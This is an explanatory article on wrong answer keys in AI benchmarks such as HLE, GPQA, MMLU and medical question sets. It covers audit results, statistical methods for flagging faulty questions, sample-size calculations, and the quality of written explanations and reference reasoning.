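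To test the labels, three reviewers independently checked five of the subjects with errors. Their agreement on whether a question had an error, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. In virology it was 0.67, so a different panel might not have found exactly 57%.

### Three error rates for HLE's biology and chemistry

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that about 29% of HLE's biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading according to published research. It combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

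HLE's makers responded with the review described in the previous section. They arrived at an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Their review also included health questions, so the two audits covered slightly different material.

The two reviews also used different standards. FutureHouse compared answers with the literature, while HLE's makers asked experts and let the question's writer reply. An answer key that depends on a recent or unpublished experiment can conflict with the literature and still be right.

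The rule for counting objections can make a large difference by itself. Imagine that 15% of the questions are faulty, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the faults but also objects to 8% of the sound questions. If the reviewers work independently, the same questions give these results:

| Rule | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 12.0% of the set | 6.8% of the set | 19% |
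| Either of two reviewers objects | 14.4% | 13.1% | 27% |
| Both reviewers object | 9.6% | 0.5% | 10% |

The lenient rule misses some faulty questions, and the strict rule flags nearly as many sound questions as faulty ones, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. For HLE's biology and chemistry questions, the three figures are good evidence that the share with faulty answer keys is well above a few per cent, but they aren't enough to tell whether it is closer to 15% or 30%.

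None of these figures applies to HLE as a whole. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the set, so an error rate of 29% in those subjects would affect about 5% of all questions. HLE's makers estimated an error rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

### How HLE-Verified sorted 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair the whole set. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the writer's explanation separately. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. In-house experts reviewed all this evidence and accepted a question unchanged only if they were satisfied with both the question and its answer.

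The second stage covered questions that looked repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections without changing what the question was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs, and in-house experts chose or combined the proposals. These were the results:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired and rechecked | 1,143 | 45.7% |
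| Left uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the 1,143 repairs to HLE changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of HLE is wrong. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many repairs changed the question or answer. Zhai and colleagues report how much models gained on all the text-only questions and how much they gained on those whose question or answer had changed. For five of the seven models, the gain on all text-only questions is 26% of the gain on the changed ones, so about 26% of the text-only questions, or roughly 560, must have changed in a way that could affect a score. Not all of these had a wrong key, since some repairs fixed only notation or formatting.

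The uncertain group partly reflects the reviewers' limits. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could check answers reliably. Among the questions that failed the first stage, they couldn't decide whether roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were valid. They could usually decide in mathematics, where they judged 60% of the answers valid and 37% invalid.

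Scores rose for every model:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, verified | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
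| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek gained 11.5. Some gains also differ between the text and the table by as much as one point, so the decimals aren't very reliable.

### Could help from models have inflated the gain?

The team used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, then measured how much better models did on the revised questions. Using models this way could raise scores even if the original answer keys were right.

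Looking for errors mainly where models disagree with the key can inflate scores. If a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right on a test with no errors, and auditors examine the 600 it missed and wrongly change 5% of those keys to the model's answer, its score rises from 40% to 43%. Nothing offsets this increase, because nobody checks the 400 questions where the model and the key agree. On a test that does have errors, some of the keys the model matched may also be wrong. Correcting them would lower the score, but auditors are less likely to notice them. Outside experts reviewed every question in HLE-Verified, which reduces this risk, but persistent failure by the models could still send a question back for another review.

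A second risk of the repairs is that a common model mistake could become the new key, because the instructions for the model that proposed repairs included earlier model responses. If this happened on 10% of the changed questions, it could raise a model's overall score by as much as 2.6 points, about a quarter of the typical gain.

One published repair shows how hard it can be to judge whether an answer is wrong. The question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. It asked what share of drafts should be accepted if the same model does both the drafting and the checking. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips calculate slightly differently in the two roles. The repaired answer is "exactly 1", which follows from the theory. An engineer who has run this test might defend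 the original. A model is more likely to give the textbook answer, so this repair probably raises scores whether or not it improves the question.

Other repairs are much safer. In one mathematics question, the original formula gave wrong values for small cases that anyone can count, so the new formula is clearly better no matter who suggested it.

The scores are another clue. If 26% of the questions changed, subtraction gives each model's score on the unchanged ones. Grok scored about 24% on the unchanged questions and 43% on the changed ones, DeepSeek about 33% and 47%, and Gemini 48% and 49%. If the changed questions had ended up as hard as the others, Grok would have gained about 4 points overall instead of 9, and Gemini 7.5 instead of 7.8.

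So the changed questions are unusually easy for the weaker models. Inflation could explain this, but so could HLE's original filter. It may have let easy questions through because their keys were wrong, and models would score well on those questions once the keys were corrected. The published scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

There is no sign that the process favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek. Zhai and colleagues also treated agreement among models only as a reason to recheck a question, and left the final decision to experts. Most of the gain is probably real, since so many of the faults they describe are clear errors. But they don't name the models used in the process, so readers can't check whether those models gained more than others. A better test would be to have new experts solve a random sample of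 the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer, and count how often their answers match the old key, the new key or neither.

### Refined sets without a published audit

HLE-Diamond, the refined version that Artificial Analysis now uses instead of the original, may well have fewer errors. But there seems to be no detailed public account of how its makers chose and checked the questions, and no independent audit. It is therefore hard to judge the quality of its answer keys from a high score, although a very high score would limit how many could be wrong.

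GPQA Diamond also seems to lack a published audit in which independent experts re-solved every question. Such an audit would be fairly cheap, since there are only 198 questions. Zhai and colleagues cite a public collection of error claims about HLE and GPQA, but it can't give an error rate because people report only the errors they happen to notice.

Gema and colleagues found that mistakes in the original MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro, even though its makers relabelled some questions. According to Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, some of MMLU-Pro's wrong answer keys were then copied into newer benchmarks that reuse its questions, so correcting MMLU-Pro wouldn't correct those copies.

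### Finding bad questions from the pattern of results

Having experts re-solve thousands of questions is expensive, so it helps to know which ones are likely to be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find them using only the models' results. The method starts with a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. A cell contains 1 if the model's answer matched the key and 0 if it didn't.

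On a sound question, strong models should do better than weak ones. Truong and colleagues measure this with the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between the results on one question and the models' total scores:

*r* = Σ(*x* − mean *x*)(*S* − mean *S*) / √(Σ(*x* − mean *x*)² × Σ(*S* − mean *S*)²)

Here *x* is 1 if a model got the question right and 0 if it didn't, and *S* is the model's total score. The maximum value is 1, and a negative value means the models that got the question right tended to be weaker.

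Here are invented results for five models on a 100-question physics test. It includes the question about the car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h, but the writer has wrongly recorded 45 km/h as the key instead of 40:

| Model | Total score | Pressure cooker | A very hard question | Car, with wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
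| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | | 0.87 | 0.71 | −0.87 |

The mean total is 70. The two models marked right on the car question scored 10 and 20 points below the mean, so the numerator is −30. The denominator is √(1.2 × 1,000) = 34.6, which gives −0.87. D and E got the point by averaging the two speeds, while A and B were marked wrong after working out the correct answer.

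The very hard question has a positive correlation even though four of the five models got it wrong. The main advantage of using the correlation, rather than only looking for low scores, is that it helps distinguish hard questions from faulty ones.

Truong and colleagues also prove that the correlation should be positive under certain assumptions. If the total score contains everything the results reveal about a model's ability, then the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

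chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's chance of answering correctly rises with ability on every question, however difficult, then scores on each question should correlate positively with total scores across models, because both rise with ability. A negative correlation means either that the assumption has failed or that the result arose by luck. A wrong or ambiguous answer key is a common reason for the assumption to fail.

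Luck matters a lot with only five models. If two of the five matched the answer key at random, they would be the two weakest one time in ten. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from one company tend to make similar mistakes. Few public datasets are that large. Stanford AIMS Lab's response matrix for HLE covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the cells are filled, so a typical question has results from about seven models.

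### What the experts found among the flagged questions

Truong and colleagues applied their approach to nine benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. For each one, they ranked the questions by a related measure, the average correlation between a question and all the others, and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious. In the highest of the nine results, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw.

The flaws varied widely. The answer key for a clinical question in MMLU marked as correct the option that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it rises. A Thai exam question asked how many nouns a passage contained. The answer was seven, but the scanning software had misread the Thai numeral 7 in the correct option as a 3. In GSM8K, which has free-form answers, the grading program sometimes accepted "7" but rejected "7.00". Multiple-choice benchmarks largely avoid this problem.

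Precision of 84% means that 84% of the questions the method flagged were wrong, not that it found 84% of the errors. On GSM8K, where an earlier team had labelled 88 of 997 questions as invalid, the measures found many errors near the top of their rankings but fewer further down, and each missed some that the others caught. The earlier team's list was also incomplete, because the expert reviewer found 16 bad questions that it had missed.

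A question that every model gets wrong has no correlation, because the results don't vary, so such questions need a separate check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, did this in the simplest way, by checking every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among 73 questions from three exams. The other questions it checked were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question.

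### When a benchmark tests several abilities

The method's main weakness is the assumption that one number can measure a model's ability. In SuperGPQA, o3-mini scored far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in science but far below it in history. If many models show the same trade-off on a test of mostly science questions, those with the highest total scores will tend to be worse at history. A sound history question could then correlate negatively with the total score.

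Testing several abilities doesn't always cause this. Truong and colleagues show that correlations should stay positive if models that are good at one skill also tend to be good at the others, and if no skill makes a correct answer less likely. The problem arises when models that are better at one skill tend to be worse at another. Benchmark makers can reduce it by calculating the correlation within each subtask, though the total is less reliable when a subtask is small.

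Land and Bikel developed a more elaborate method and tested it with 114 models and 20,986 questions or comparisons from seven benchmarks. For each question, they fit two curves to the results. In the first curve, the chance of matching the answer key approaches 100% as models get stronger, while in the second it falls to zero. A question is suspicious if the second curve fits better. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label.

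A much simpler ranking, by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. Both figures depend on labels that GPT-5.4 produced by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so they partly measure whether models agree with other models. Because judging GPQA Diamond's keys takes specialist knowledge, Land and Bikel assumed all of them were correct when calculating these figures, so their study is not evidence that those keys are right.

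Simple automatic checks still miss many errors even when combined. Song and Park combined a language-model classifier with their test that replaces distractors with unrelated text. The combination flagged 11 of 373 MMLU questions, including four of the nine that the MMLU-Redux experts had marked as flawed.

### Using a model as the auditor

A stronger model can examine the suspicious questions before an expert does. Gema and colleagues tried this with models from 2024 and got poor results. The best setup, Claude 3 Opus with passages from a search index, found 84% of the errors in MMLU-Redux, but most of the questions it flagged had no error.

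Models have improved a great deal since then, and a better audit design also helps. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of 612 questions. The four leading models had disagreed on 445 of these, all twelve tested models had missed another 107, and the remaining 60 were chosen at random from those all twelve had answered correctly. Claude wasn't shown a question's group or the models' answers, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. If it flagged the key as wrong, a second reviewer had to defend the key, and the flag counted only if that reviewer gave up.

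The auditor flagged 136 questions, and 125 of those flags survived. On 94 questions, no model had matched the key but at least eight had agreed on one other answer. Only 59 of those questions had a flag that survived. So the key may be defensible even when most models agree on another answer, although the auditor could also be wrong. Because a model was checking models, misconceptions they share could survive both rounds. The researchers released the flagged questions so that doctors can review them.

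### How many questions to check

Flagging methods find errors cheaply but can't estimate how common errors are, because they look where errors are most likely. An error rate needs a random sample. If a share *p* of the questions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

For 100 questions, *p* is 2.95%. An audit that finds no errors in 100 random questions therefore still allows an error rate of about 3%, which would be 75 wrong questions in a set the size of HLE. The table shows how much larger samples help:

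| Random questions checked | Highest plausible rate if none are wrong | Plausible range if 6% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% to 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4% to 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% to 8% |

HLE's makers based their 15.4% figure on 300 questions, so if their reviewers had checked the whole public set, they would probably have found a rate between 11% and 20%.

These calculations assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half and find none in 100 questions, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Deliberately adding errors to some questions can show how many the reviewers miss.

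*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an AI audit of MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with free-form answers. Five copies of the auditor reviewed 1,047 test questions, and at least four copies flagged 279 (26.6%) as suspicious. In an early check, doctors agreed with the reported error in seven out of seven reviews. This is encouraging, but seven agreements in a row would still happen 5% of the time if doctors agreed with only 65% of the flags. For thirty agreements in a row to be equally likely, doctors would have to agree with about 90% of the flags.

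For a small set such as GPQA Diamond, it is better to check every question. For a large one, auditors can check a random sample within each subtask to estimate the error rate, then spend the rest of the budget on flagged questions. They should report results for the random sample and the flagged questions separately.

### When errors change the ranking

If every model loses a point to the same wrong key, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. Wrong keys change the ranking only if some models match them more often than others, and if the models' scores are close enough for that difference to reorder them.

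Suppose 6% of the answer keys are faulty, and model A answers 95% of the sound questions correctly while model B answers 93%. The sound questions then give A a lead of 0.94 × 2 = 1.9 points in the overall score. To overtake A, B must match the faulty keys at a rate at least 31 percentage points higher than A's, since 1.9 / 0.06 = 31. If A led by only half a point on the sound questions, a difference of 8 points would be enough.

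The larger audits are consistent with this arithmetic. HLE-Verified raised scores by about 8 to 11 points, but no model overtook another, and most were several points apart. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The only change in order was between two DeepSeek models, which had been tied and ended up 0.3 points apart. Part of the rise in scores was inevitable, because the auditor mostly saw questions that at least some models had missed.

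A few faulty questions matter more on GSM8K because many models score near the top. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models tested on the original benchmark, but the second-highest after another team revised it.

The evidence in MMLU-Redux that flawed questions change model rankings is weaker than it first appears. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology when they counted only sound questions. But their ranking on all the questions included several dozen models, and only ten of those were ranked on the sound questions. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound, and the ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right, so just three questions separated the top models from the bottom.

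Wrong answer keys can't explain the human sexuality results. GPT-4 scored 91% on all the questions but 43% on the sound ones, which make up most of the set. If its answers had been the same both times, it would have missed more questions in the sound subset than in the full set, which is impossible. The difference must come from something else, such as a change in the test format or more refusals.

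Models that have memorised a benchmark can benefit from its errors. One reward model, which developers use to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel think the model may have been trained on the benchmark data, or that its developers tuned it too closely to one benchmark. Auditors can test for contamination by checking how often a model agrees with wrong labels, because there are few good reasons to match them.

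### Correcting a benchmark after release

HLE's makers accepted error reports from the public until 21 March 2025, removed and replaced flagged questions, and finalised the set of 2,500 on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. FutureHouse, Alibaba and HLE's makers have since released vetted or refined versions, so an HLE score can now come from any of several versions of the test.

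Comparing scores across benchmark versions can be badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 scored eight or nine points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on each version, but its 39.0% on the original text-only questions is almost the same as Opus 4.5's 38.8% on the verified ones. Published scores should therefore include the benchmark version.

Benchmark makers can reduce the confusion by giving every question a permanent identifier and publishing a list of changes with the reason for each. If they correct only a question's answer key, they can rescore models already tested from their saved answers. If they change the stem or an option, the saved answers are no longer valid, so they need to retest the models or leave the question out of comparisons.

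Benchmark maintainers can keep some questions that turn out to have no answer. *Scalable Stewardship* suggests keeping MedCalc questions whose patient notes lack the necessary information and changing the correct answer to "not available", which tests whether a model recognizes that information is missing. In a multiple-choice set, some answerable questions would also need this option, because otherwise its presence would give away the answer.

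## What are the written explanations for, and how good are they?

Someone who repairs a faulty question needs to know what its author meant, and the written explanation is often the only guide. In an ordinary test, models don't see the explanation and the scoring program doesn't use it, so even a nonsensical explanation doesn't affect any leaderboard.

### What an explanation adds to the key

If a reviewer answers the question about the car's average speed without seeing the answer key and gets 40 km/h, when the key is 45, the reviewer knows only that someone has made a mistake. If the written explanation is "45 is halfway between 30 and 60", the reviewer can see that the question's writer made the mistake by averaging the two speeds.

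Explanations also expose hidden assumptions. If the explanation for the sealed flask relies on a constant volume, the reviewer can check whether the stem specifies a rigid flask. Requiring writers to explain why each distractor is wrong also helps, because a writer who can't do so may have written a second right answer.

HLE required a detailed explanation with every question. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* says the explanations were for verifying accuracy. But an explanation can only serve that purpose if someone works through it, and HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify one fully if that would take more than five minutes.

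### The weakest part of HLE

Among the 1,832 HLE questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, the explanations were in worse condition than the questions or the answers:

| Subject | Invalid answers | Invalid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36.8% | 65.9% |
| Biology and medicine | 38.2% | 66.4% |
| Chemistry | at most 32.7% | 70.3% |

These are shares of the questions that failed the first check, not of all HLE questions. If mathematics questions failed at the overall rate of 73%, about 48% of all HLE mathematics questions would have an invalid explanation. The true figure could be higher, because a question could be accepted despite a faulty explanation.

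Many of the invalid explanations belong to questions whose answers may be correct. Of the failed mathematics questions, 66% had an invalid explanation and 37% had an invalid answer, so the reviewers rejected the explanation but not the answer in at least 29%.

In physics, they judged only 10.9% of the explanations invalid but were undecided about another 67.0%. In engineering and the humanities, they judged almost none invalid but were undecided about roughly three-quarters. With so many undecided cases, the low rejection rates are not evidence that the explanations are good.

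The verdicts are also coarse, since a long proof with one missing step and an argument for a false conclusion can both count as invalid. Zhai and colleagues don't appear to report how often two reviewers agreed about an explanation.

### Missing steps, false facts and broken notation

For the questions they repaired, Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults in the explanations into ten types. Notation errors made up 63% of these faults in computer science and 40% in chemistry. Notation errors include wrong symbols, wrong units and formatting that changes the meaning, such as 10³ printed as 103.

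The most common fault was type 3 in both mathematics (40%) and biology and medicine (45%). It is unclear what type 3 means, because the paper's list of explanation faults defines it as contradicting established facts, but it appears in the results as missing information. That label may have come from the separate list of question faults, where number 3 is missing information. If so, the most common fault in these subjects was contradicting established facts.

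The published cases include both kinds of fault. One database question asked for the cost of combining two tables without storing intermediate results. The explanation reduced the size of the tables first, which broke that condition and gave the wrong cost. A medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original solution placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, instead of the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

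The speculative-decoding question is harder to classify. It asked what share of drafts is accepted when the same model both drafts and checks the text, and Zhai and colleagues changed the key from "less than 1" to "exactly 1". The new key follows from the acceptance rule:

chance of acceptance = min(1, probability under the checking model / probability under the drafting model)

When the same model fills both roles, the two probabilities are equal. The original explanation relied on small numerical differences between the operations that graphics chips use in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues labelled it as contradicting established facts.

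But chips do produce such differences. The fault is arguably an unstated assumption, since the author was thinking of a real test run but didn't specify one in the question. A reviewer who saw only the key would probably have taken "less than 1" for a plain mistake. The explanation points to a better fix, which is to add "in exact arithmetic" or "on a real graphics chip" to the stem.

### A standard for judging explanations

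A good explanation is correct and complete, and it cites a source for any fact the reader can't work out. It also shows why every distractor is wrong, and it lets a reader identify the key from the question and the explanation alone.

As a precedent for that last test, *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021) describes a set of Chinese medical questions whose makers checked that a reader could reach the correct answer by reasoning from the question, options and explanation. The test requires hiding phrases such as "so C is correct", as well as the reasons against the wrong options, which would reveal the answer by elimination. *MedExpQA* (2024), a set with explanations by doctors, separates out the text about wrong options and has a version that masks direct references to the options.

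Here are two explanations for the question about why potatoes cook faster in a pressure cooker. The options are that the water boils at a lower temperature (A), that it boils harder at the same temperature (B), and that it boils at a higher temperature (C). The first explanation is weak:

*C is correct. The tight lid creates high pressure, and high pressure cooks food faster.*

The second is better:

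*The sealed lid traps steam, which raises the pressure. Water boils when the pressure of its vapour matches the pressure around it, so under higher pressure it has to get hotter first. At twice normal atmospheric pressure it boils at about 120 °C instead of 100 °C (steam tables, saturation temperature at 2 atm). Potatoes soften faster at higher temperatures. A would be true if the pressure fell, as it does on a mountain. B is wrong because the temperature rises. In an open pan, boiling water harder only turns it into steam faster.*

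| Requirement | Weak version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes, but vague | Yes |
| Complete | No, it omits the link between pressure and boiling point | Yes |
| Sourced | No | Yes, for the boiling point |
| Covers every distractor | No | Yes |
| Leads to the key | No, a reader who thinks pressure lowers the boiling point could still choose A | Yes |

A hurried reviewer could easily approve the weak version because nothing in it is false. But testing only whether an explanation leads to the key can let a wrong explanation through, such as "halfway between 30 and 60", which leads to 45 km/h. An expert still has to check that the reasoning is true.

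### Explanations in medical question sets

Medical exam questions often come with explanations, because students use them to revise. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The explanations average 66 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is short for an argument that has to rule out three wrong options. The team used Grammarly, a proofreading program, to clean the text under human supervision, but doesn't say that doctors checked whether the explanations were medically correct.

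In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) call the quality of MedMCQA's explanations unsatisfactory but give no measurements. Some of the questions are carelessly worded. Physicians who reviewed a sample for *Medmarks* (2026) found one that asks when "Blockers" are indicated, and had to guess that it meant beta-blockers. A writer who had to explain how the drug works would probably notice the missing "beta", which a proofreading program is unlikely to catch.

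Chen and colleagues built two sets with much longer explanations that cover both right and wrong options. One has 1,524 cases from the medical journal JAMA, with explanations averaging 632 tokens, and the other has 308 questions from the study site Medbullets, with explanations averaging 413. They describe these explanations as high-quality, but the only ratings they collected were for explanations written by models.

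An explanation doesn't guarantee a correct key either. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports that medical students found a wrong key in MedExQA, which includes explanations, on a question about which nerve is associated with chewing. That is only one example, and no one seems to have published an audit in which doctors checked a random sample of explanations from any of these sets, so the explanations' error rates are unknown.

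### Can models write the explanations?

Chen and colleagues gave models the correct answer and asked them to explain why it was better than the other options. People with advanced degrees in medicine or healthcare then rated the explanations for 30 Medbullets questions, with three ratings for each:

| Average rating for | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.61 | 4.53 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.35 |
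| Completeness | 3.35 | 2.67 |

Both models scored lowest on completeness, which meant explaining why each option was right or wrong. The models are from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better, but there seem to be no comparable ratings of their explanations.

The models also had an advantage, because the keys they explained were presumably nearly all correct. A benchmark maker needs to know whether a model given a wrong key would object, making it useful for review, or invent a plausible defence, making the mistake harder to find. Planting some wrong keys among the questions would test this.

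Automatic measures are no substitute for expert ratings. Chen and colleagues compared eleven of them with the human ratings of GPT-4's explanations, and the highest correlation was 0.32. With 30 questions, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. All eleven correlated negatively with completeness. On one measure of consistency, the model with the best score had mostly copied text from the question.

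### Does explaining improve the questions?

Having to explain a question might make its writer notice faults. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested this in a randomised trial in which online workers wrote four-option questions about short passages. One group only wrote questions, while another also wrote one to three sentences explaining the reasoning and what made each question challenging. Each group produced about 1,500 questions.

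The researchers wanted questions that were easier for people than for models, and writing explanations didn't help. On questions where all the human checkers agreed, people outscored the model RoBERTa by 7.0 points in the first group and by 5.5 points in the group that wrote explanations. The gap was 13.9 points in a third group, which received training and feedback from experts.

Writing explanations did not appear to reduce the number of faulty questions either. The team discarded questions if most checkers called them invalid or no answer won a majority. Based on the published totals, this removed 4.2% of the first group's questions and 6.3% of those from the group that wrote explanations. But explaining may have made the answers harder to guess. A model that saw the passage and the options but not the question scored 70% on the first group's questions and 58% on the second's.

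The trial is weak evidence about expert-written benchmarks. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48% were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were trivial remarks, such as that answering requires good knowledge. The rest were generally much better. Nangia and colleagues offered workers no explicit incentive to write good explanations and didn't screen out those who wrote bad ones. They point out that requiring explanations might work better with stricter screening. A physicist who has to defend an answer key to another physicist is in a very different position, but there seems to be no similar trial with experts.

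### Grading a model's reasoning against a reference

Explanations can affect scores if testers use them to grade how a model reached its answer. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had ten medical experts write step-by-step reasoning for 500 questions from existing sets. A second model then judged a tested model's reasoning by comparing it with the experts' steps.

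In one example, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital, and the question asks which microorganism is the most likely cause. The reference has three steps: the signs suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that the patient caught it in hospital, and the most common cause in such a patient is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama 3.3 70B got the first two steps right but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. It scored 2/3 for reasoning, though ordinary scoring would give it zero.

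The reference made a large difference to how well the judge matched human experts across twelve models:

| Who scored the reasoning | Range of the models' average scores | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45% to 76% | – |
| Judge with the reference steps | 48% to 77% | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without them | 82% to 91% | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the reference, the judge gave high marks to nearly everything. Some of the agreement in the second row may come from the experts and the judge relying on the same list of steps, so it doesn't prove that the list is right. Scores also depended on the choice of judge, with larger judges giving Llama's reasoning 52% to 55% and three small ones giving it 70% to 89%.

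This method can penalise a model for leaving out obvious steps or for reaching the answer by a valid route the experts didn't write down. That might help explain why MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model, scored higher than OpenAI's o3. Zhou and colleagues interpret the result as better medical reasoning, but a model that spells out every step has more chances to match the list.

Other evidence suggests that model judges can be useful. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 355 reasoning steps, partly by how well they matched a reference. Its agreement with a human rater had a kappa of about 0.7, but that rater was a single medical student. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that on complex tasks such as diagnosis, model judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, which is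 close to the best a judge can do when experts supply the standard.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prepared the reference reasoning in *Classroom Final Exam* more carefully than most benchmark makers do. The 449 problems come from university courses and aren't multiple choice. Instructors wrote the solutions, and repeated use in class gives people chances to find errors. A model split each solution into small questions with checkable answers, and people with graduate degrees reviewed the result. Gao and colleagues argue that the explanations in other benchmarks often justify a known answer without showing how to find it.

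The short steps helped locate failures. On problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, it typically got 80% to 90% of the individual text-only steps right when given the correct earlier steps. A model can be this accurate on single steps and still fail most full problems. If it got each of 11 steps right 85% of the time, independently, it would complete the whole chain only 17% of the time.

A full reference solution can make grading less accurate when only the final answer needs checking. Gao and colleagues had a judge mark model responses. It agreed with experts 89.7% of the time when it compared whole responses with whole solutions, and 98.0% when it extracted and compared only the final values. The number of wrong responses it accepted fell from about 20 to about one. A long, fluent response with many correct steps can apparently lead a judge to miss a wrong result.

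Testers should therefore grade the final answer separately and use the explanation only to grade the reasoning, one short step at a time. Writing such steps takes a lot of expert time. The experts on *Classroom Final Exam* spent 945 hours on screening, revision and checking, or about two hours for each problem in the final set. A benchmark maker with a smaller budget could prepare step-by-step references for a random sample of questions in each subtask.

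## Does picking the right option show that a model understands?

Researchers have no agreed test of understanding, but they can look for its usual signs. Someone who understands average speed, for example, can work out an answer without being given options, handle a changed version of the question, and use the idea outside an exam. A multiple-choice score doesn't directly measure any of these abilities.

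### Recognising an answer and producing one

A model can test the options to answer the question about the average speed of a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. The two halves take two hours and one hour, and the whole trip would also take three hours at a steady 40 km/h, so 40 is right. Testing the options uses some physics, but it is easier than finding the average speed without them.

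A model can also use the options to detect its own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues give an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy (roughly, disorder) when nitrogen gas expands reversibly. The correct answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's entropy change and got 2.88 J/K. That wasn't an option, so it picked the nearest, 3.2. A stronger model might have inferred from the missing 2.88 that it had misread the question, a clue it wouldn't have had without options.

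### How answer matching works

Answer matching tests whether a model can produce the answer. The model is given the question without its options and writes a reply. A second model, the matcher, then compares the reply with the recorded key. In Chandak and colleagues' version, the reply must contain at least as much information as the key, so "Labrador" matches the key "dog" but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1%. The matcher doesn't have to determine whether the reply is true, so it can grade replies to questions it couldn't solve.

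Simple text comparison isn't good enough for scoring written answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right option on 58.7% of a set of medical questions. When it wrote short answers instead, it scored 10.9% by text comparison and 49.2% with a grading model.

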